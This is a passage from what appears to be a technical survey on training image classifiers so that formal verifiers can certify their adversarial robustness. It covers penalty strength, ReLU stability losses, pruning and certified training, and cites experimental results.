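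Verification time limits how large a comparison is practical. An experiment might compare no regularisation with the three regularisers, using eight settings of each, ten seeds and 100 images. At five minutes per image, verification at one radius could take 2,700 hours on a single processor. A faster plan is to choose one setting per method first, using linear relaxation without branch and bound on validation images. Full verification of the chosen settings then takes at most 333 hours, or about two weeks. The quick bound used for tuning needs to be fairly tight, because a global slope bound would have put the cross-Lipschitz penalty at a disadvantage on MNIST.

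Varying the initialisation or the dataset as well soon produces too many combinations to test them all. A Latin hypercube design spreads a limited number of runs evenly over the range of each factor. Researchers have used this design with several regularisers, initialisations and seeds on two image datasets. They checked the networks by reachability analysis, which follows sets of possible values through a network, as star-set methods do, and found that some training routines made verification easier. The design is useful for finding promising combinations, but it tests each one in only a few runs, so the best candidates still need a direct comparison over many seeds.

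## Setting the strength of the penalty against clean accuracy

A stronger penalty usually makes a network smoother, but beyond some strength it also lowers its accuracy. That threshold depends on the dataset and the training method. The best setting also depends on the radius at which the network must be certified, so finding it takes a search.

### Why strong penalties cost accuracy

Consider two inputs of different classes at distance $D$, and suppose that the difference between the two classes' scores changes at a rate of at most $L$. This difference must be positive at one input and negative at the other, so the two margins satisfy

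$$m_1+m_2\le LD .$$

If two differently labelled inputs are a distance $D$ apart and have equal margins, a slope of $L$ limits each margin to $LD/2$. Yang and colleagues found that the closest differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 are about 0.21 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a slope of 10 limits each of their margins to about 1.05.

A small margin is not an error, and any positive slope is enough to separate two inputs. Accuracy falls because the training loss rewards large margins, and with a limited slope, a large margin for common images can mean misclassifying a rare one nearby. Suppose that nine training images of class A lie at one point and a single image of class B lies 0.2 away. If class A leads by $a$ at the first point, its lead at the second is at least $a-0.2L$, so the lowest possible total loss is

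$$9\log(1+e^{-a})+\log(1+e^{\,a-0.2L}).$$

With $L=1$, this is smallest at $a\approx2.2$, where class A also leads by about 2.0 at the B image. The B image is classified correctly at the minimum only if $0.2L>\log 17$, which requires a slope above 14.2. A penalty that keeps the slope below this value causes the B image to be misclassified, although a much flatter function could classify all ten images correctly.

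Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, prove a more general limit. Let $R$ be a penalty that is zero for constant functions, and let $C$ be the average training loss of a constant prediction. If $f_\lambda$ minimises the loss plus $\lambda R$, then

$$R(f_\lambda)\le \frac{C}{\lambda},$$

because the constant prediction is always available at a total cost of $C$. In the ten-image example the best constant has a loss of 0.325. If the penalty is the Lipschitz constant, any $\lambda$ above 0.023 therefore forces the slope below 14.2 and loses the B image. The proof also shows that the training loss rises at most in proportion to $\lambda$, so a weak enough penalty costs little.

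The same argument applies to weight decay, and to dropout where its exact penalty is known. For a Jacobian penalty, the inequality limits the slope only at the training inputs. The argument assumes that training finds the minimum, which is not guaranteed for deep networks.

### Two strengths of weight decay with a known slope bound

Most sweeps report accuracy and attack results but not margins. *Lifted Regression/Reconstruction Networks* (Høier and Zach, 2020) also reports margins, for an unusual kind of network whose slope is bounded by design. A lifted network finds its hidden values by solving an optimisation problem instead of computing them layer by layer. In this version, each hidden layer must both follow from the previous layer and be able to reconstruct it, so no hidden layer stretches Euclidean distances. Only the last layer can stretch them, so its spectral norm $\rho$ bounds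 the slope of the whole network.

Weight decay was applied only to the last layer, at strengths of 0.00005 and 0.0005. The predicted class is then certain to stay the same for any input change shorter than $m/(\sqrt2\,\rho)$. The table lists the results for the weaker setting first. Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) have the same format as MNIST.

| Dataset | Slope bound $\rho$ | Median margin | Median certified radius | Clean accuracy |
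|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 1.08 | 97.2% → 95.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.95 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.41 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 85.6% → 80.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.07 → 0.41 | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 85.7% → 82.4% |

The slope bound fell by more than half on every dataset, but the margins fell too, so the certified radius grew by only 37% to 79%. Accuracy fell the most and the radius grew the least on Kuzushiji-MNIST. The margins probably didn't fall further because these networks, unlike those trained with cross-entropy, learn to output fixed targets of 0 and 1, which work against uniform shrinking.

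On MNIST, the better weight decay strength depends on the radius. The weaker decay is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images, but the stronger decay certifies more predictions at radius 1. Certification at that radius requires a margin of 0.65 with the stronger decay, slightly below the median margin, so more than half of the predictions are certified. With the weaker decay, it requires a margin of 1.33, well above the median, so fewer than half are certified. These proportions are not certified accuracies, because Høier and Zach measure the margin from the predicted class and therefore include misclassified images. Two strengths are also too few to locate the best one.

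### Sweeps of gradient penalties

Finlay and colleagues trained a ResNeXt, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. One term, with strength $\lambda_{\text{avg}}$, penalises the average length over a batch, and another, with strength $\lambda_{\max}$, penalises the largest. The attacked accuracy below is for a Euclidean radius of 0.1. The median distance is the perturbation size at which attacks made the network misclassify half of the test images.

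| $\lambda_{\text{avg}}$ | $\lambda_{\max}$ | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.9% | 46.0% | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 96.4% | 86.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 95.9% | 87.5% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.6% | 89.7% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 94.0% | 89.1% | 0.52 |

The mildest penalty more than tripled the median distance and slightly raised clean accuracy. Raising $\lambda_{\text{avg}}$ tenfold then increased the distance by about half and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Raising $\lambda_{\max}$ tenfold as well increased the distance by only 8%, lowered clean accuracy by another 0.6 points, and slightly lowered attacked accuracy at radius 0.1. The strongest setting is therefore worth considering only for larger radii.

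With each of these settings, attacks that could change every pixel by up to 8/255, the usual limit, caused more than 90% error. For comparison, Finlay and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues that had 54.2% error under attacks of that size, but 12.8% error on clean images.

The loss gradient was a poor guide to the best penalty strength. Raising $\lambda_{\text{avg}}$ from 0.01 to 0.1 more than doubled the average loss gradient on test images, from 0.55 to 1.19, even though attacks needed larger changes to succeed. A less confident network has larger loss gradients, which may explain the increase.

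Hoffman and colleagues varied the strength of their Jacobian penalty on one MNIST network and two CIFAR-10 networks. A stronger penalty generally made the networks more resistant to noise and attacks, but the loss of clean accuracy varied. They report that the penalty can typically double the distance an attack needs to succeed without much loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNet they tried strengths of 0.0001 to 0.001, a tenth or less of the 0.01 they used on the smaller datasets. Neither they nor Finlay and colleagues computed certificates, so the strength that gives the highest certified accuracy could be quite different.

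### When weight decay stops adversarial training

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, show what happens when weight decay is much too strong. They trained VGG networks, a family of deep convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 images attacked at a largest-change radius of 8/255. A decay of 0.0005 gave the best accuracy under attack. They then raised it in steps from 0.001 to 0.009:

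- The training error rose as the decay increased.
- From 0.006, the margin was negative. They define it as the 5th percentile over attacked training images, so more than 5% of those images were misclassified.
- At 0.009, the error was 90% on both training and test images, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Training also failed completely at a weight decay of 0.01. In Abuduweili and Liu's small MNIST networks, that value gave the highest certified accuracy of the strengths they tried, so a setting that works well for one task can fail on another. The effect of weight decay depends on the learning rate too. At Xiao and colleagues' initial rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.01 shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, which halves it in about 700 steps if the loss gradient does not offset the shrinkage. With a decay of 0.0005, halving takes about 14,000 steps.

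The gap between training and test error under attack was smallest at weight decays of roughly 0.003 to 0.007, about 6 to 14 times the value that gave the best accuracy. Tuning for a small gap would therefore have made the penalty far too strong, since a network that does equally badly on training and test data, for example by guessing, also has no gap.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights cannot fit attacked training images. In their experiments, adversarial training consistently led to larger weights than ordinary training. They also prove an upper bound on the gap that is proportional to the product of the layers' weight norms, which is a reason to keep weights small. For their VGG networks the bound exceeds a billion, so it does not help in choosing the penalty's strength.

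### How small the slope can be if the network fits its data

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, prove a lower limit on the slope of any network that nearly fits a certain kind of random data. The data are $n$ random points on a sphere of radius 1, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. The network has one hidden layer of $k$ units. Its output weights have Euclidean length at most $A$, and the weights entering each hidden unit have length at most $B$. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is at least

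$$\frac{c}{AB}\sqrt{\frac nk},\qquad c\approx 0.007 .$$

More data raise this minimum and more hidden units lower it. Smaller weights also raise it, which seems odd, since small weights limit the slope from above. For this network the upper limit is $AB\sqrt k$, and both limits can hold only if

$$(AB)^2\ge \frac{c\sqrt n}{k}.$$

With smaller weights than this, no network of that width can fit the labels, which is the extreme case of too much weight decay.

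The theorem's constants are too loose for practical use. For 50,000 points, 100 hidden units and $AB=1$, it gives a minimum slope of about 0.16. A simple distance argument gives a higher minimum. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a function that fits opposite labels exactly needs a slope of about 1.4.

For deeper networks, the minimum is proportional to $\sqrt n/(2B)^L$, where $L$ is now the number of layers and $B$ limits the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit. If $B$ is above one half, the minimum falls exponentially with depth. Husain and Balle conclude that a smooth fit requires a large enough network, but they do not show that a large network will be smooth. Their data also has random labels, which make it harder to fit smoothly than natural images, where very similar images usually belong to the same class.

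### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues hold that adversarial training inevitably lowers clean accuracy, while others, including Goodfellow and colleagues, have argued that it should raise clean accuracy. The mildest penalty in the CIFAR-10 sweep improved both robustness and clean accuracy, so the disagreement is mainly about larger radii.

The robust accuracy a classifier can reach depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose that, in one dimension, class A is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and class B between 1 and 2. A threshold at 1 classifies every input correctly, but inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 cannot be robust at a radius of 0.1, so robust accuracy is at most 90%. If a gap of more than 0.2 separated the classes, robust accuracy could be 100%.

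Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that real image classes overlap. For example, a photograph that looks like a cat could show a dog from behind. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero when the same input could belong to more than one class. In their analysis, requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of an input effectively blurs each class's distribution over that neighbourhood, which increases the overlap.

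By one calculation, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so if that is right, little room for improvement remained. The limit falls as the perturbation radius grows.

Yang and colleagues' measurements of class separation suggest the opposite, at least for the images in the dataset. Ordinary label uncertainty cannot explain the low limit either. The best network in the CIFAR-10 sweep misclassified only 3.6% of clean test images, so the Bayes error without perturbations cannot be much higher than that. Nearly all of the 32.5-point shortfall in Zhang and Sun's limit must therefore come from the blurring.

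The effect of the blurring depends on what lies between the known images in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An estimate that spreads each class smoothly around its examples may create overlap that doesn't exist. Measuring distances between existing images can miss unusual images that would fill the gaps. The 67.49% is therefore better treated as an estimate than as a proven limit, and a network with higher certified accuracy at the same radius would refute it.

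Relaxing the robustness requirement may reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers whose prediction must stay the same only with a certain probability over the neighbourhood. It links their unavoidable error to the unavoidable error under full robustness in a much smaller neighbourhood. But a verifier's proof has to cover every point, so the relaxed requirement doesn't help someone who needs a certificate.

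Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it from the available images. Certified training adds its own trade-off because it minimises a loose bound on the worst-case loss. Sweeping the penalty strength measures the combined drop in clean accuracy for a particular network, whether or not robustness and accuracy must conflict in principle.

### Signs of too little and too much regularisation

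One sign of too little regularisation is that attacks succeed on many validation images at the chosen radius. No verifier can certify those images, so the network has to change. Another sign is that the next stronger setting raises certified accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. If attacks mostly fail but the verifier still certifies few images, the bounds may be too loose, and a stronger penalty of the same kind may not fix that.

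With too much regularisation, training accuracy falls and margins on the training images shrink towards zero or become negative. Clean accuracy drops while the certified radius barely grows. In the extreme case, the network predicts the same class for every input, which is easy to detect by counting how often it predicts each class.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure tunes one regulariser at a time:

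1. Fix the norm, radius, input scale, verifier and time limit. Decide in advance how much clean accuracy the application can afford to lose.
2. Train a baseline without the penalty, then train networks at strengths that increase tenfold, such as 0.00001 to 0.01 for weight decay and 0.0001 to 1 for a Jacobian penalty. For dropout, rates of 0.11, 0.2, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67 roughly double the penalty factor $p/(1-p)$ each time. If the best result is at the end of the range, extend it.
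3. Plot clean accuracy against certified accuracy on validation images, using several seeds per setting if possible.
4. Discard every setting for which another has both higher clean and higher certified accuracy. The remaining settings form the frontier. Choose the one with the highest certified accuracy within the allowed loss, then try strengths about three times higher and lower.
5. Retrain the chosen setting and the baseline with new seeds, and evaluate them on test images that played no part in the search.

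Suppose that a sweep gives these invented results on ten classes:

| Strength | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 97.6% | 73% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 69% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The frontier consists of the penalty strengths 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A strength of 0.01 suits an application that can lose half a point of clean accuracy, and 0.03 is worth trying next. If the application can lose two points, 0.1 is the better choice. At a strength of 10, the network gives the same answer for every input.

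The number of validation images limits how finely one can tune the penalty strength. A certified accuracy of 58% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when measured on 100 images and 1.6 points on 1,000, not including variation between seeds.

The best result in a sweep is usually partly due to luck, so certified accuracy tends to be somewhat lower with the new seeds. The average over those seeds on the test images is the figure to report, even if another setting now looks better.

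## Training the network so that the verifier can finish

When attacks fail on most images but the verifier still runs out of time, the network can be trained to be easier to verify. Some methods do this by removing weights and keeping ReLUs from switching between active and inactive when the input is perturbed. Certified training, which takes more compute, directly minimises a verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss.

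### Why a smooth network can still time out

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases in branch and bound, and a network's slope does not determine how many of its ReLUs are unstable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that uses ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to make stable ReLUs unstable without changing the network's function. The rewritten network has the same slopes, margins and robust radii as the original but is harder to verify.

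Many small weights cause a related problem. If every input to a unit can move by up to $\epsilon$, the unit's interval extends $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ to either side of its centre. The L2 penalty adds up $w_i^2$, so two units with the same penalty can have intervals of very different widths. For example, if a unit has 784 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a single nonzero weight of 0.28 gives the same sum of squares, 0.0784, as 784 weights of 0.01. The interval extends 0.028 to either side with the single weight and 0.784 with the 784 small ones, which is 28 times as far.

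An attacker can reach the ends of the wide interval in the first layer by choosing the direction in which to change each pixel. In later layers, the inputs depend on one another, so part of the extra width comes from looseness in the bound.

Weight decay rarely removes a weight completely, because its pull fades as the weight shrinks. An L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$, pulls equally hard at every size. For example, let the loss for one weight be $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$ and the penalty strength be 0.1. When $a=1$, weight decay gives a weight of 0.91 and L1 gives 0.90. When $a=0.05$, weight decay gives 0.045 and L1 gives exactly zero. Training by small gradient steps usually leaves such weights near zero rather than exactly at it, so people follow the L1 penalty with pruning, which sets the tiny weights to zero.

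Zero weights also help because exact verifiers often pass linear constraints to a general-purpose solver, and every zero weight removes a term from a constraint.

### Removing weights and ReLUs

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) measured what each of these steps contributes. They trained a small convolutional network on adversarially perturbed MNIST images, with each pixel changed by at most 0.1, then added the steps one at a time. Their verifier encoded each query as a mixed-integer program, with a time limit of 120 seconds per query.

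| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + pruning of ReLUs | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + ReLU-stability loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

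Attacked accuracy hardly moved, while certified accuracy rose by 75 points. The five networks resist this attack about equally well, and the difference is almost entirely in what the verifier could prove. The first row even had an advantage, because Xiao and colleagues gave that network an hour per image and tested only 100 images. (For the same reason its solving time is not comparable with the others.)

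The L1 penalty produced most of the speedup. Xiao and colleagues set its strength to 0.00002, the highest value that did not reduce clean accuracy. They then pruned every weight smaller than 0.001. Pruning nearly halved the solving time but barely changed the number of unstable ReLUs, so the size of the constraints evidently affects solving time too.

The ReLU pruning step replaces each unit that is active on fewer than 10% of the training images with a constant zero. It removes the ReLU from each unit that is inactive on fewer than 10%, so that the unit passes its input straight through. Neither kind of unit can be unstable afterwards, and accuracy fell by only 0.05 points.

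The experiment does not include weight decay, so it does not show how much of the L1 result comes from exact zeros and how much from smaller weights in general.

### A penalty on unstable ReLUs

The last row of the table adds a loss that targets instability directly. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lowest and highest values that can enter a ReLU within the perturbation region. Their product is negative exactly when the unit is unstable. A penalty based on the signs alone would have no useful gradient, so Xiao and colleagues use a smooth substitute for each unit,

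$$-\tanh(1+u\,l),$$

and add the sum over all units to the training loss, with a small weight.

In the hand-worked network at radius 0.3, the input to the second unit ranges from $-0.1$ to 1.1. The product of these bounds is $-0.11$, and the penalty is $-0.71$. The input to the first unit ranges from 0.9 to 2.1, so that unit is safely active, and its penalty is $-0.99$. Adding a constant $b$ inside a ReLU changes the product at the rate $u+l$, which is 1 for the second unit, so gradient descent raises the constant and moves the interval away from zero. The Jacobian penalty has no such gradient in a ReLU network, so it cannot move the bends this way.

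The formula has two weaknesses. The hyperbolic tangent is nearly flat for a badly unstable unit, so the penalty has little effect on it. The penalty also depends on the scale of the weights. Halving the weights into the second unit lowers its penalty from $-0.71$ to $-0.75$, although the unit still becomes unstable at the same radius.

Training needs $l$ and $u$ for every unit at every step, so the method for computing them must be fast. Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, with an improvement for units that are certain to be active. Such a unit passes its input on unchanged, so the weight matrices on either side of it can be merged, which lets terms cancel that plain intervals would bound separately. In the hand-worked network, plain intervals give a lowest margin of $1-4\epsilon$, while the improved version gives the exact value, $1-2\epsilon$, as long as both units are active.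 In the third layer of the MNIST network trained without the stability loss, plain intervals overestimated the number of unstable units by 121% and the improved version by 37%. Because of these overestimates, some stable units are penalized needlessly, but every unstable unit is still penalized.

The next table compares networks without and with the stability loss, in that order. All of them use the L1 penalty and both kinds of pruning.

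| Setting | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 → 98.7 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 91.6 → 94.3 | 6.4 → 0.5 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.4 → 98.1 | 93.1 → 93.1 | 86.5 → 89.8 | 9.4 → 1.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.8 → 97.3 | 91.6 → 92.1 | 78.0 → 80.7 | 11.8 → 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.6 → 61.1 | 51.6 → 49.9 | 45.5 → 45.9 | 21.8 → 13.5 |
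| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.7 → 40.5 | 31.3 → 26.8 | 7.1 → 20.3 | 82.9 → 22.3 |

On MNIST the solver ran 4 to 13 times faster, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10 it ran 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. These figures exclude the time the verifier takes to compute bounds and set up the program, which often exceeded the solving time. Including it reduces the speedup to between 1.3 and 3 times. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a stronger stability loss made solving 65 times faster than no stability loss, but lowered clean accuracy by a full point.

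At radius 0.1 on MNIST, the verifier proved 94.33% of the images robust and found that at most 94.38% could be, so only five images in 10,000 remained undecided. It also found counterexamples for about 75 images on which projected gradient descent had found none.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the stability loss nearly tripled certified accuracy but may have made the network less robust. True robust accuracy was between 7.1% and 31.3% without the loss and between 20.3% and 22.7% with it. The loss removed more than 90% of the unstable ReLUs and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST one.

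Larger networks are also harder to verify. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a six-layer network kept 93.3% accuracy under attack, but the verifier proved robustness for only 59.6% of the images tested, compared with 80.7% for the small network.

### Other ways to stabilise ReLUs and tighten bounds

Xu (2024), in *Understanding and Enhancing Neural Network Verification Performance*, also identified neuron stability as the limiting factor, after generating varied benchmarks to find where existing verifiers fail. Xu then trained networks to have fewer unstable neurons and changed a verifier so that it stabilises neurons during the proof. One of the training methods, bias shaping, adjusts the biases of unstable ReLUs during training.

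The stability loss needs bounds for a particular radius, and a network trained for one radius may be hard to verify at another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid bounds altogether. They compare the values entering the ReLUs at an image $x$ with those at a nearby image $x'$. If $z_i$ is the list of these values in layer $i$, the training loss is

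$$\ell(x)-\beta\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\sum_i\frac{1}{\gamma_i}\cos\big(z_i(x),z_i(x')\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and the last term measures how much the two output distributions differ. The factors $\gamma_i$ give small layers more influence. The search for the $x'$ with the least consistent behaviour uses a few gradient steps, as in an adversarial attack.

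Unlike the stability loss, the cosine does not change when all the values in a layer shrink by the same factor. It is only a rough proxy for whether units stay on or off, which is what matters for verification. For example, the lists $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(10,\,-0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.9998 even though the second unit has switched off.

The method nevertheless worked well on MNIST. Liu and colleagues trained networks at a radius of 0.3 and gave α,β-CROWN 120 seconds for each of 1,000 images. On their largest network, with 1.9 million weights, the verifier proved 46.3% of the images robust at radius 0.2. It proved at most 2.3% robust when the network was trained with TRADES, ordinary adversarial training or the ReLU-stability loss, although accuracy under attack was about 96% for all four methods. At radius 0.3, it proved no images robust for any of the four.

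The comparison with the stability loss is weaker than it looks, because Liu and colleagues' baseline may have lacked the L1 penalty and pruning that Xiao and colleagues used. On a small network at radius 0.3, Liu and colleagues' version of the loss left only 1.4% of the units stable and gave 3.9% certified accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had reached 80.7% with those steps on a network of about the same size. The stability loss and the consistency loss seem to complement each other, since combining them gave the small network 79.0% certified accuracy, though clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

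Manifold regularisation, a related method, penalises differences between a network's outputs at neighbouring inputs, on the assumption that the correct function varies slowly along the surface where the data lie. Jin and Rinard (2020) used it in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* to reach 21% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 without certified training. Xiao and colleagues reached about the same accuracy, 20.3%, with a rather different regulariser. Certified training now does much better at this radius.

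Bounds can also be loose when few ReLUs are unstable. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues prove in *T4V* that interval bounds lose no precision between linear layers if all the weights in each layer have the same sign. Mixed signs cause the loss. For example, suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each move by 0.01, two units compute $x_1+x_2$ and $3x_1+3x_2$, and the output is five times the first unit minus three times the second. The output equals $-4x_1-4x_2$ and can move by only 0.08, but interval bounds allow 0.28.

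They therefore penalise negative weights nine times as heavily as positive ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, more queries finished in time, usually with some loss of clean accuracy, which was largest in the deepest network. A query counted as finished whether it ended in a proof or a counterexample, so their "verifiability" is not certified accuracy. The theorem also can't cover the last step of a robustness proof, because a margin is the difference between two scores and its weights generally have mixed signs even if every weight in the network is positive.

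### Weight decay and verification time

Few studies directly measure how weight decay changes verification time, and the clearest measurements come from control engineering. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) train small networks (two hidden layers of 32 units) to identify the states from which a controller can keep a machine safe indefinitely, then verify the result over the whole range of states. The systems have two to six state variables.

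They compared weight decay with two regularisers meant to keep ReLUs from switching between active and inactive. The signal-to-noise loss reduces the variation in the ReLUs' inputs. Activation pattern alignment adds random noise to each training state and compares each ReLU's input before the noise, $z$, with its input after, $\tilde z$. It applies a penalty only when the two have opposite signs, and training then increases their product $z\tilde z$ until the signs match. The table gives the time taken by the final, successful proof, in seconds.

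| Task | No regulariser | Weight decay | Signal-to-noise loss | Pattern alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 30.0 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,597.5 | 12.4 | 393.3 | 11.6 |
| Lane keeping | 202.4 | 8.0 | 1,540.9 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | Not finished | 141.0 | Not finished | 2.9 |
| Cart and pole | Not finished | 133.2 | 1,009.1 | 171.5 |
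| Point mass | 1,216.6 | 61.2 | Not finished | 48.2 |
| Robot arm | 178.3 | 7.0 | 1,071.8 | 5.5 |
| Robot dog | Not finished | 1,043.9 | Not finished | 311.9 |

Plain weight decay made the proof 10 to 200 times faster on the six tasks where the verifier could finish on the unregularised network, and it made the proof feasible on the other three. Pattern alignment made the proof faster still on six of the nine tasks. Networks trained with it also marked more of the safe states as safe, so they lost less performance. The signal-to-noise loss slowed the proof on several tasks, so a penalty meant to stabilise the ReLUs does not always make a network easier to verify.

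Yang and colleagues attribute the verification times to the number of linear regions in each network, which they estimated by counting the distinct on-off patterns of its neurons at a million random states. Weight decay lowered the count in the networks used to assess safety but raised it in those used to model how the machine moves. Pattern alignment lowered it in both by a factor of four to five.

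It is unclear how far this carries over to image classifiers. These proofs cover the entire input space of a tiny network, so the total number of regions matters. A robustness proof covers only a small neighbourhood in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so what matters is how many ReLUs can switch within it. I expect weight decay to help there too, but probably not by a factor of 200.

### Certified training

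Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the loss. Let $\underline g_j$ be a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's lead over rival $j$ within the perturbation region. The verified loss is the cross-entropy computed from these bounds,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline g_j}\Big),$$

and it can never be lower than the true worst-case loss. In the usual version, the bounds come from interval bound propagation. In the hand-worked network at radius 0.2, the clean loss is 0.31 and the true worst-case loss is 0.44. Intervals give a lowest margin of 0.2 instead of 0.6, so the verified loss is 0.60. Training can reduce it by making the network more robust or by making the intervals tighter, and both raise certified accuracy.

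At the start of training, the intervals are so wide that the verified loss is nearly useless. Practitioners therefore begin with clean images, then gradually increase the radius and shift weight from the clean loss to the verified loss.

Training with tighter bounds often gives worse networks, although a tighter bound should give a better training signal. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trace this to how the bounds respond to changes in the weights. A common form of linear relaxation sets the slope of the line below an unstable ReLU to 1 if $u>-l$ and to 0 otherwise. For a unit with $l=-1$, lowering $u$ from 1.01 to 0.99 makes the lower bound on its output jump from $-1$ to 0. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps. Interval bounds avoid this problem because they change continuously. Some tight relaxations also have no jumps, but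 they depend on the weights in such a complicated way that they are still hard to optimise.

Pure interval training has the opposite fault. It demands that the loosest bound succeed, and the network gives up a lot of clean accuracy to satisfy it. The most successful recent methods soften the demand by bringing in an attack. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses,

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},$$

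where $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at an attacked image. The first loss is never below the true worst case and the second is never above it, so a mixture can come closer than either. In the hand-worked network with $\alpha=0.5$, it is 0.52. SABR instead applies interval bounds to a smaller box around an attacked image. With a box of half the radius, the same network has a lowest margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51. Neither loss is a guarantee. The guarantee comes afterwards, from a complete verifier at the full radius.

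Ordinary penalties are still useful in certified training. For a linear two-class model, the interval bound on the margin is exactly $m-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so the verified loss already contains an L1 term. The effect of that term shrinks for images with large margins, whereas a separate L1 penalty keeps acting on every weight. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) include an L1 penalty in all their searches because it has proven beneficial, and they tune its strength along with everything else. Lin and colleagues combined an interval loss with their penalty on negative weights, which is computed from the L2 norms of the positive and negative weights. The verifier finished more queries, but clean accuracy fell. Accuracy under attack fell somewhat on MNIST but rose on CIFAR-10.

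Kaulen and colleagues single out other settings as controlling the balance between clean and certified accuracy: the weight of the verified loss, the size of SABR's box, and the training radius, which often works best when it is larger than the radius to certify.

### Current accuracies, and proofs that still time out

Kaulen and colleagues re-evaluated four methods: plain interval training, CROWN-IBP (which adds linear relaxation at the output), SABR and MTL-IBP. Earlier papers had usually compared a single tuned network per method, but Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 tuning runs per benchmark and kept every network that no other network beat on both clean and certified accuracy.

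Much of the apparent progress came from tuning. When retuned, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best earlier result at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. SABR still had the highest clean accuracy at that radius, and MTL-IBP narrowly had the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the frontier between clean and certified accuracy, and the differences were modest.

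Ladner and colleagues list results for six networks trained with the same software library. Each is a normal or wide version of a seven-layer convolutional network. The Tiny ImageNet dataset contains small photographs in 200 classes. The verifier α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
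|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
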